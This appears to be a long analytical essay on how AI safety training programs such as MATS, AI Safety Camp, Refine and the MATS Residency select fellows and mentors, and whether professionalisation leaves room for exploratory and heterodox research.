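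In such a market, a credential becomes more valuable to its holder but less valuable to the field. When ten good junior researchers compete for one supervised post, the employer needs a quick way to choose, and a fellow from a well-known program has an edge. The credential affects who gets the post, but the post exists either way. Raising the bar in Spence's signaling model has the same effect, since applicants spend more to be sorted into the same jobs.

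### The generalist shortage

Kairos and Constellation argued, largely from hiring experience, that generalists are now scarcer than researchers. They found that an advertisement for a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a program manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the main requirements. They counted more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for everyone else, with about 300 places a year. Aspiring generalists had no equivalent of MATS where they could prove themselves, and organisations did not want to try out an unknown junior in a job that everyone else depended on.

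Żurek reached much the same conclusion and found senior operations staff particularly scarce. Organisations could find people who had experience or people who shared their concerns about AI, but rarely people with both. The lack of a head of operations can prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers.

Teichman, Żurek and Kairos agree closely, but their evidence is not independent. Żurek had worked in AI safety for four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and on Teichman's interviews, and warned that this could bias the review. Kidd commented on both pieces before publication. Kairos and Constellation made their case while announcing a program for generalists. All of them may be right, and their direct experience of hiring is some evidence, but nobody has published the vacancy figures that Thomas-Walters suggested collecting.

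It is also unclear whether generalists are missing or employers fail to recognise them. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who do this work, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, had been doing it for 130 years. Żurek had already explained that such people are hard to find because their job titles rarely mention field-building, but the reader thought organisations were looking in the wrong places.

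Several people with long careers in other industries have complained that when they tried to move into AI safety, recruiters checked whether they had attended the right events and knew the right vocabulary, but could not interpret 15 years of experience elsewhere. Spence described how an employer's mistaken low opinion of a group of workers can last indefinitely, because the employer learns what the group can do only by hiring some of its members.

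Employers also have a reasonable case for favouring former fellows. Someone writing about the shortage compared two hypothetical candidates for a management job, a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager and an experienced technology company manager with an MBA. The writer thought employers would prefer the former fellow because MATS looked like proof of commitment. A reader who had hired many people agreed with the choice but gave a different reason, which was that they could teach a researcher to manage adequately but could not teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. The writer was persuaded. If that is right, a research fellowship is relevant evidence about applicants even for jobs that involve no research. Résumés can also mislead employers. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials,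 while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

### New programs for generalists

Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, scheduled for 15 June to 28 August 2026 with 15 to 30 places. Residents spend the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then carry out a project such as a specialist conference, a travel fund or a recruitment system shared by several small organisations. Selected residents can continue for another three months. The organisers hope most residents who want a job will have a full-time one at a suitable organisation within a year of finishing, so the first cohort's results are not due until August 2027.

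MATS added its track for founders and field-builders that autumn. Both programs let people show what they can do without putting an employer's payroll or grant administration at risk. Having run a conference is also better evidence of ability than an interview. But even with 30 residents, the Generator Residency is tiny next to 2,000 research fellows, and new credentials attract more applicants. In 2025 someone who had surveyed the field's full-time programs found only three for people outside research, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. If generalist fellowships stay that selective, they will help employers judge only the few people who get in.

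### The argument over prestige

AI Safety Camp has deliberately stayed out of the competition for prestige. Remmelt Ellen told a critic that the organisers did not try to acquire it. Ellen liked the camp's name because it sounded like a bootcamp and put off people who were looking for admiration or influence. Ellen also thought reputation was poor evidence that a program works, because a program can cultivate one to attract busy mentors and choosy grantmakers.

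The critic, an alignment researcher, admitted that reputation was a flawed guide but did not want to rely entirely on personal judgement. The critic thought the prestige of programs like MATS attracted extremely able people. The camp's recent publications seemed unimpressive by comparison. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop.

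Ellen replied that the camp is meant to help people on the edge of the field find out whether research suits them, and does not push them to publish in selective places. Ellen added that much of the most valued work in AI safety first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals, and that past camps had produced about 50 pieces of research, counting online posts. That is a fair defence of a program for beginners. But Ellen also accepted papers as a basic check and said that a relative decline in papers, grants and jobs in later editions would have been concerning. The critic's count suggests a decline in papers, though some projects from later camps may not have had time to reach a journal.

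Ellen's point about motives has some theoretical support. In Spence's example, everyone values higher pay equally. If some people also enjoy the status of a famous program, they will put more effort into getting in than equally able people who care only about the work, and the program will favour them unless its assessors can tell the difference. A program without status avoids this problem. Still, MATS mentors rated their fellows highly for commitment in 2023, and nobody has published comparable ratings for camp participants, so there is no evidence so far that prestige has done much harm of this kind.

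Prestige is also more useful to MATS than it would be to the camp. MATS depends on senior researchers volunteering their time, which they are more likely to do if they expect excellent fellows. The camp looks for research leads who are not yet well known, so it can manage without prestige. But this may make it harder for the camp to raise money, since grantmakers with many proposals to read are tempted to judge by reputation too.

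## Room for exploratory and heterodox research

Programs that compete for prestige, mentors and good placement figures may leave little room for research that nobody yet knows how to judge. This includes exploratory and heterodox research, which need different kinds of protection.

Exploratory work has no settled question or method and may produce no paper within a program's term. In the discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a MATS mentor recalled a three-month exploratory internship in 2017 with the researcher Owain Evans. The mentor spent it "basically sitting around and thinking about AI safety" and produced little apart from some blog posts, but believes it encouraged deeper thinking later on.

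Heterodox work rejects assumptions or methods that the field's main employers and funders favour. Most of these organisations want experiments on today's language models. A minority of researchers think these models are too unlike a real mind to reveal much about how to align one, and prefer to use mathematics, philosophy and close reflection on how people think.

Research can be exploratory without being heterodox. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, among the ideas that developed in the program. Early work on them was exploratory because nobody knew how well the technique would do, but it was not heterodox because AI companies already wanted to understand the inside of their models. Exploratory work mainly needs time, while heterodox work also needs a backer who is willing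 to doubt what most of the field believes.

### The argument for loss

The critics of professionalization have made several separate complaints, which fit together as one argument:

1. Selection favours experience that assessors easily recognise.
2. Mentors come mostly from established laboratories and institutes.
3. Terms of 10 to 16 weeks reward projects that yield a paper.
4. Placement rates reward programs whose fellows fit existing jobs.

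The conclusion is that entry programs now have less room for exploratory and heterodox research than they used to. To support this claim about change, the premises must be true today and must have been less true of the informal programs.

### Recognisable experience

MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have a track record relevant to the stream they choose. In the empirical track, a relevance multiplier lowered the research scores of people from distant fields. One applicant, new to AI and without a PhD or programming skills, looked for a stream devoted to thinking, writing and being challenged. But most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the applicant was unsure about applying.

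Original thinkers are hard to recognise from a written application, even for people who want them. MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations in 2024, and the most widely accepted way to identify such a person was long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One interviewee suggested that MATS interview everybody who passed an initial screen, which would have meant 1,991 interviews in summer 2026.

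But the informal programs also favored certain backgrounds. The MATS pilot recruited from an AI safety reading course. A reader commenting on Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), an account of a short-lived research incubator, observed that MATS had so far recruited almost entirely from AI safety and two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists. A linguist outside those communities would probably not have heard of MATS.

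Programs favour applicants with recognisable experience, but they did so before 2023 as well. The kind of experience they look for has shifted from knowing the field's arguments towards skill in machine learning. This makes it harder for theorists who can't program to get in, and easier for engineers who have never read an AI safety forum.

### Where the mentors come from

Most of the mentors' employers that MATS names in its advertisements are AI companies, government institutes or well-known non-profits. This list doesn't show how many mentors each employer supplies or what those mentors work on, but MATS published more detail about the winter 2024–25 round, when 87 researchers applied to be mentors.

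Twelve advisers rated these mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas. MATS usually accepted anyone with an average of at least 7. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialist advisers. Kidd calls the mentors chosen for variety "diversity picks".

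Only one of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Six worked on AI control or on attacking models to find weaknesses, and six on interpreting models, though most named several fields. Such a panel might seem likely to turn theorists away.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
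|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

The agency track included agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and research on how AI could learn human values. Its applicants succeeded slightly less often than the 44% average, but more often than those in interpretability, a mainstream subject. The diversity picks may have helped, although MATS did not say how many of the six were chosen that way. MATS added five advisers for the next round, two of whom work on cooperative AI.

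The track labels are broad, however. In late 2025, someone looked at the five mentors in the latest agency track and found that two worked on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, and only two were trying to work out what agency is. The same person counted six mentors working on roughly that question in an early cohort, probably winter 2022–23, which had far fewer mentors in total. Kidd agrees that MATS has moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors. Of the four premises, this one has the best evidence of a change over time.

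One critic went further and said MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. Kidd added that the decision had been hard and that the committee advising on it included experts in their field. The critic confirmed meaning those two, admitted not knowing the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across.

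The critic still objected, reasonably, that deferring to a committee did not relieve MATS of responsibility for which research it supports. MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisers, who help it pick mentors, who pick fellows. If most advisers share an assumption, everyone further down the chain is likely to share it, even when each choice is careful and honest. Diversity picks correct for this only if MATS staff can tell a neglected idea with an average rating of 5 from a poor one.

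### Short terms and early results

The mentor who had spent three months thinking in 2017 went to the poster session of a recent MATS cohort and found that a large majority of the projects looked "shallow". Deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but few of the projects seemed even to be heading toward it. The mentor thought that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess, regardless of what their mentors would prefer. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole term without producing much.

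Program length cannot explain any decline in room for exploratory research, because the earlier informal programs were no longer than the professional ones. The first AI Safety Camp lasted ten days. One participant in the MATS pilot, which gave people about two months for original work, remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds.

Most MATS fellows now also continue past the main program. MATS told applicants for autumn 2026 that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Few fellows publish during the main program. Those who continued in spring 2024 told MATS that after ten weeks they were only building momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had published something by May 2026, compared with 62% of the summer 2024 fellows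 without an extension and 94% of those with one.

The pressure probably comes more from decisions made during the term than from its end. A fellow who wants an extension has to convince someone after a couple of months that the project deserves one. When Kidd mentioned that MATS's workshops on AI strategy had attracted little interest, another participant blamed the competition for extensions. Kidd answered that 75% of the last cohort had received an extension, so the pressure might not be great. But fellows don't know in advance whether they will get one, and a clear early result is the safest way to secure it.

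### Jobs that already exist

MATS held its 31 interviews in 2024 to keep its program in line with what safety teams needed. It sorted researchers into three types but acknowledged that few people fit one type perfectly.

| Type | What they do | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Develops new ideas that link theory with experiments | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and learns from each | High almost everywhere, especially at AI companies |
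| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Rising as organisations approach 20 staff |

AI companies had long lists of experiments waiting for someone to run them. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and did not need a second. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few promising directions rather than many speculative ones. Universities valued Connectors somewhat more. One interviewee complained that there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". MATS was receiving many applications from aspiring Connectors and warned that there were few openings for theoretical research that does not start from current AI methods.

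A critic objected that MATS had presented the study as an account of what technical AI safety needs, when it described only whom organisations wanted to hire. The critic had the impression that nearly all experts, at least until recently, expected their own alignment plans to fail. If so, their hiring preferences are a poor guide to what the field is missing. The critic compared mainstream research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and wanted much more money for talented newcomers to spend up to three years attacking the core problem in their own way, even at the expense of existing research. Nobody can specify such research in advance, because finding the right question is much of the work.

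Another participant replied that useful research often starts when someone tries something simple and gets a surprising result. This participant argued that people who have not yet done the preliminary work cannot know which part of a problem will be hardest. The critic answered that most researchers were not trying to solve this problem at all.

They disagreed mainly about whether today's language models resemble the future AI systems that could be dangerous. If the resemblance is close, experiments on current models are worthwhile and employers are right to want Iterators. If it is not, a program could place every fellow and still prepare most of them for the wrong task, so its placement rate would not show whether it had trained them well.

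MATS said it had meant to describe the job market, not endorse it, and changed the study's title. It also pointed to theorists it had supported, including Vanessa Kosoy, who studies alignment through the mathematics of learning, and John Wentworth, who studies what kinds of agents selection tends to produce. MATS had good reason to tell newcomers about the market, since someone who trains for three months as a theorist may not find a job or a mentor afterward.

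It is less clear whether placement rates themselves do much harm. The rate MATS published from its 2024 survey counted independent researchers as placed, so a theorist living on a grant would not have lowered it. Nobody has shown that MATS turns people away to protect its figures. But a program that asks employers whom they want to hire and adjusts to their answers will favour existing jobs even if it never publishes a placement rate.

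### Fewer weak fellows, fewer striking ones

The premises make it likely that the average fellow now chooses a safer project than the average participant did before 2023. This doesn't mean that the field has lost unusual research. Kidd accepts that the share of strong Connectors among fellows seems to have fallen, but believes that their number has generally risen as cohorts have grown. For example, if 6 of 30 fellows were strong Connectors in an early cohort and 12 of 120 are now, the share has halved while the number has doubled. The number matters more if the field needs only a handful of new ideas. However, Kidd gave no counts, so nobody else can check the claim.

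Someone who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the later cohort included excellent people. The fellow found a few people in the 2023 cohort very impressive and fewer in 2025, but the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people. A reader suggested that early participants, whom MATS selected more for their interest in what was then a niche subject, were worse on average but more varied, and so included more people at the very top. The reader admitted this was mostly armchair reasoning.

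If a field advances mainly through its best few people, a more consistent cohort could achieve less than an uneven one. MATS's mentor ratings are a partial test of whether its cohorts became more consistent. In summer 2024, the middle half of fellows had ratings between 6.38 and 8.12 out of 10, a range of 1.74 points. The range shrank to 1.50 the following winter and 1.19 in summer 2025, then returned to 1.50 in winter 2026. The narrow range in summer 2025 fits the fellow's impression. But different mentors rated each cohort, the ratings don't go back to 2023, and the middle half leaves out the most striking fellows.

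The fellow also found that some people in the 2025 cohort seemed never to have thought much about whether AI could cause human extinction, and proposed testing applicants on the basic arguments without internet access. Such a test might improve motivation, but it would not obviously make research more varied, because it would favour people who already know the AI safety literature over, say, a biologist with an unfamiliar idea. People who want more heterodox research often join people who want fellows to know the field's older arguments in criticising MATS, but the two groups would choose different applicants.

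Someone else replied that early AI safety needed conceptual work, but that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out. Another reader asked what "good" meant, since the field seems to have few ideas likely to solve alignment.

### New ideas from new people

Kidd defends growth mainly by arguing that most smart people do not work on AI safety, so the field needs outreach and larger programs to produce new research agendas. If ideas are scarce, Kidd argues, the field should try many approaches and expect a few to succeed. Besides sparse autoencoders, good examples from MATS include developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training, and the organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus.

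These successes support having a program like MATS more than they support making it bigger. Timaeus started in 2023, before MATS had its largest cohorts, and recent fellows have had little time to produce anything comparable. Newcomers to a large program may also bring no new ideas. Another participant in the discussion warned that it is hard to keep people working on the right problem because they drift to easier ones. Another reader pointed out that if growth is very fast, newcomers arrive before the previous group has absorbed the field's existing knowledge. This is a real drawback, but it is not all bad for heterodox research, because people who absorb a field's knowledge tend to absorb its assumptions too.

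A former participant in ARENA's first cohort, who also organised the first Pivotal fellowship, argued for starting new programs rather than only expanding existing ones. Many capable people never apply to MATS or Constellation's Astra because they can't relocate, need financial security or don't think they are the kind of person such programs want. Smaller programs could appeal directly to historians, debaters, financial traders or people who investigate using public sources. New programs also tend to attract people willing to take a risk on something unproven, and in the organiser's experience this willingness may be loosely correlated with later success.

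The organiser also acknowledged that nobody knows how many people the existing programs miss, and that some applicants care more about a program's reputation than its fit. Readers added that a wider choice of programs could be valuable without being the top priority, and that extra training achieves little if there are no jobs afterward. Still, if new programs attract bolder people because they are new, an established program like MATS, which is no longer a risky choice, can't attract them the same way.

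### Programs built for unusual research

Refine was the most direct attempt to produce new research agendas. Adam Shimi started it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, because the existing programs mostly taught people to follow established researchers. Fellows received about $3,000 a month for three months, plus housing and travel. They were supposed to spend a month examining different models of the alignment problem and two months inventing, testing and discarding ideas. Conjecture did not require them to work on its research.

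Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 on its original aim of creating researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed more training. The five had published about 25 posts between them, and all would have highly recommended the program.

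Shimi blamed Refine's design. The program had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, so it attracted similar people. It had not selected hard enough for those who could generate ideas, correct their mistakes and cope with working alone, and it had taken too long to teach participants the problem in depth. Shimi then closed Refine, partly because MATS was supporting more conceptual research and partly to work on the problem directly.

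None of Refine's five participants developed a radically new agenda, but this is weak evidence that the idea cannot work. Even if one participant in ten could develop such an agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. People who discussed Refine in 2024 thought that three months was far too short, and that it would be fairer to judge whether participants seemed to be on their way to something new. Kidd offered to consider funding a successor.

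PIBBSS, now also called Principles of Intelligence, brings people from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. Shimi thought it had assembled a more varied group than Refine, though it too had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment. It has taken in work that fits poorly elsewhere, and it supported both of the mentors whom MATS dropped. Iliad focuses on the mathematics of alignment, and Kidd cited the two organisations' joint residency as the kind of incubator the field needs more of. These programs make MATS's choices less important, since a theorist whom MATS turns down has somewhere else to go. But Coefficient Giving's main donor also funds PIBBSS, so PIBBSS is not fully independent of the preferences of the field's largest funder.

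AI Safety Camp's current rounds have no established mentors. This removes one of the main filters on heterodox ideas, though the organisers still choose among the research leads' proposals. One critic complained that the camp was open to an argument that aligning AI is impossible, which the critic thought was probably "crankery". A program that admits heterodox work will sometimes support ideas that are wrong, and outsiders may judge the program by them. The camp's small budget lets it support early work on an unusual idea, but not several years of research.

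AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, did not ask its 30 participants to produce any output. Its organisers believe that people who have to produce results quickly in an unsettled field must adopt someone else's way of framing the problem. At first, participants did not believe their output would go unjudged, and they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them to do ambitious theory and not to expect much progress within a month. Participants taught one another, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic. The organisers concluded that the next seminar should have fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard.

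On average, participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. It is too early to know whether any of them will develop a new approach. The organisers expect that finding the right question will matter more as AI gets better at well-specified problems, which fits what employers told Teichman about automation. Kidd adds that AI may make theorists' ideas easier to test.

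### The MATS Residency

MATS has responded to some of these criticisms with its Residency, in which residents propose their own research. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a program that will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months and pay them $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on computing. MATS planned to make final offers for the first intake by the end of December 2026, so there are no results yet.

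The Residency has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people who are moving into AI safety, and MATS also recommends it to alumni who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company. Anchor offers one to two years as a staff researcher, particularly to people whose work doesn't clearly fit elsewhere. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas. People could easily use Bridge while they wait for conventional jobs, so the case that the Residency supports unusual research depends mostly on Anchor and Incubation.

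At Kidd's estimate of $40,800 per place, one resident's annual salary would pay for about four to seven more places in the ordinary fellowship. MATS is therefore betting a considerable sum on long projects. The residents already have a substantial body of work, though, whereas the critic of the 2024 study wanted to fund newcomers without a plan.

Residents will have much more time than fellows, but their work will still be assessed. MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* explains that they work in blocks, typically of 12 weeks, and submit evidence of progress after each one. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisers reviews it. Someone who stays for two years would go through about eight reviews. MATS calls its advisers "a resource, not a line of oversight", but they can recommend whether support should continue, which is a form of oversight.

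### Can professional funding protect independence?

Regular reviews are useful because a researcher working alone can spend a year on a mistake that a colleague would have spotted in an afternoon. In 2024, Kidd doubted that no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years would do much good for young researchers who lacked mentors, feedback and support. Incubation applicants must say what evidence would make them change or stop their project, which is a sensible way to stay honest about a risky idea.

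Twelve weeks of good exploratory work may leave only a list of failed approaches as evidence. MATS says that residents can take risks and that it does not want an arbitrary writing schedule to interrupt Anchor residents. The Residency could protect exploratory work better than most jobs or degrees do if reviewers accept a well-explained failure as progress. But if they expect positive results at every review, residents will learn to plan in 12-week projects. MATS could make its promise more credible by guaranteeing the first year's salary regardless of the early reviews.

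Heterodox work is harder to protect, because more time does not help if the reviewers reject its premises. The Residency's advisers come from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and government institutes. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* names three favoured areas: the safe automation of alignment research, evidence for safety decisions and policy, and the safety of AI agents. MATS adds that it does not mean to limit anyone's research. An applicant who thinks all three are distractions may apply, but would have to persuade people who probably disagree.

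Universities are an imperfect alternative. Kidd suggested doctorates, which offer three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, much freedom. Critics replied that students still have to publish and please that supervisor. One critic knew roughly a dozen of the professors on a list of academics interested in AI's existential risks, and guessed that only one or two of that dozen would happily support a truly exploratory student.

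Professional funding can give people without savings years to work on a hard question, and so far nobody has found a cheaper way to do this. It can protect heterodox research only if some of the people who decide on renewal do not share the majority's assumptions. MATS could let each resident name one member of the renewal panel, or give a few advisers with minority views a budget to award independently.

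### Measuring the range of topics

Nobody has published a measurement of how the range of topics in entry programs has changed. MATS has compared applicants across five cohorts by number, education and whether they were students, but not by what they wanted to study. Its five tracks in winter 2024–25 divided research by subject, while its summer 2026 tracks put most experimental work into one empirical track, so the figures by track can't be compared directly.

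The limited evidence on whether research has narrowed is mixed. A participant in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort recalled that a third to a half of its projects were about interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. A year later, only 18 of 77 fellows were in the interpretability track. Theory may have become a smaller part of MATS research while the experimental work became more varied.

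A simple statistic would make such comparisons more precise. If p is the share of fellows in each topic, the effective number of topics is

N = 1 ÷ Σp²

N is 5 if five topics have equal shares, and close to 1 if one topic has nearly all the fellows. Based on the track figures for winter 2024–25, N was 4.8 for mentor applicants, 4.7 for the mentors MATS accepted and 4.4 for the fellows. Choosing mentors hardly reduced variety in that round, at least between tracks, and assigning fellows to them reduced it slightly.

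Project descriptions would be better than tracks for detecting heterodox research, because tracks are too broad. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) lists the projects of the summer 2025 cohort, and researchers could collect similar lists from other cohorts and from AI Safety Camp. After removing names and dates, they could have two people classify each project by its question, its method and whether it assumes that current language models resemble future AI. A language model could classify the projects first, with people checking a sample. To identify heterodox projects, the researchers could ask a panel of employers and funders which ones they would have supported, without telling them which programs the projects came from.

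The study would have to compare samples of equal size, because a cohort of 120 will cover more topics than a cohort of 30 even if its fellows are no more adventurous. It would also have to combine several cohorts. If theory fell from 20% of a cohort of 60 to 10% of a cohort of 120, the difference could plausibly be chance, but the same fall across two cohorts of each size probably would not be. Including the topics that rejected applicants proposed would help show whether programs turn away unusual research or fewer people now propose it.
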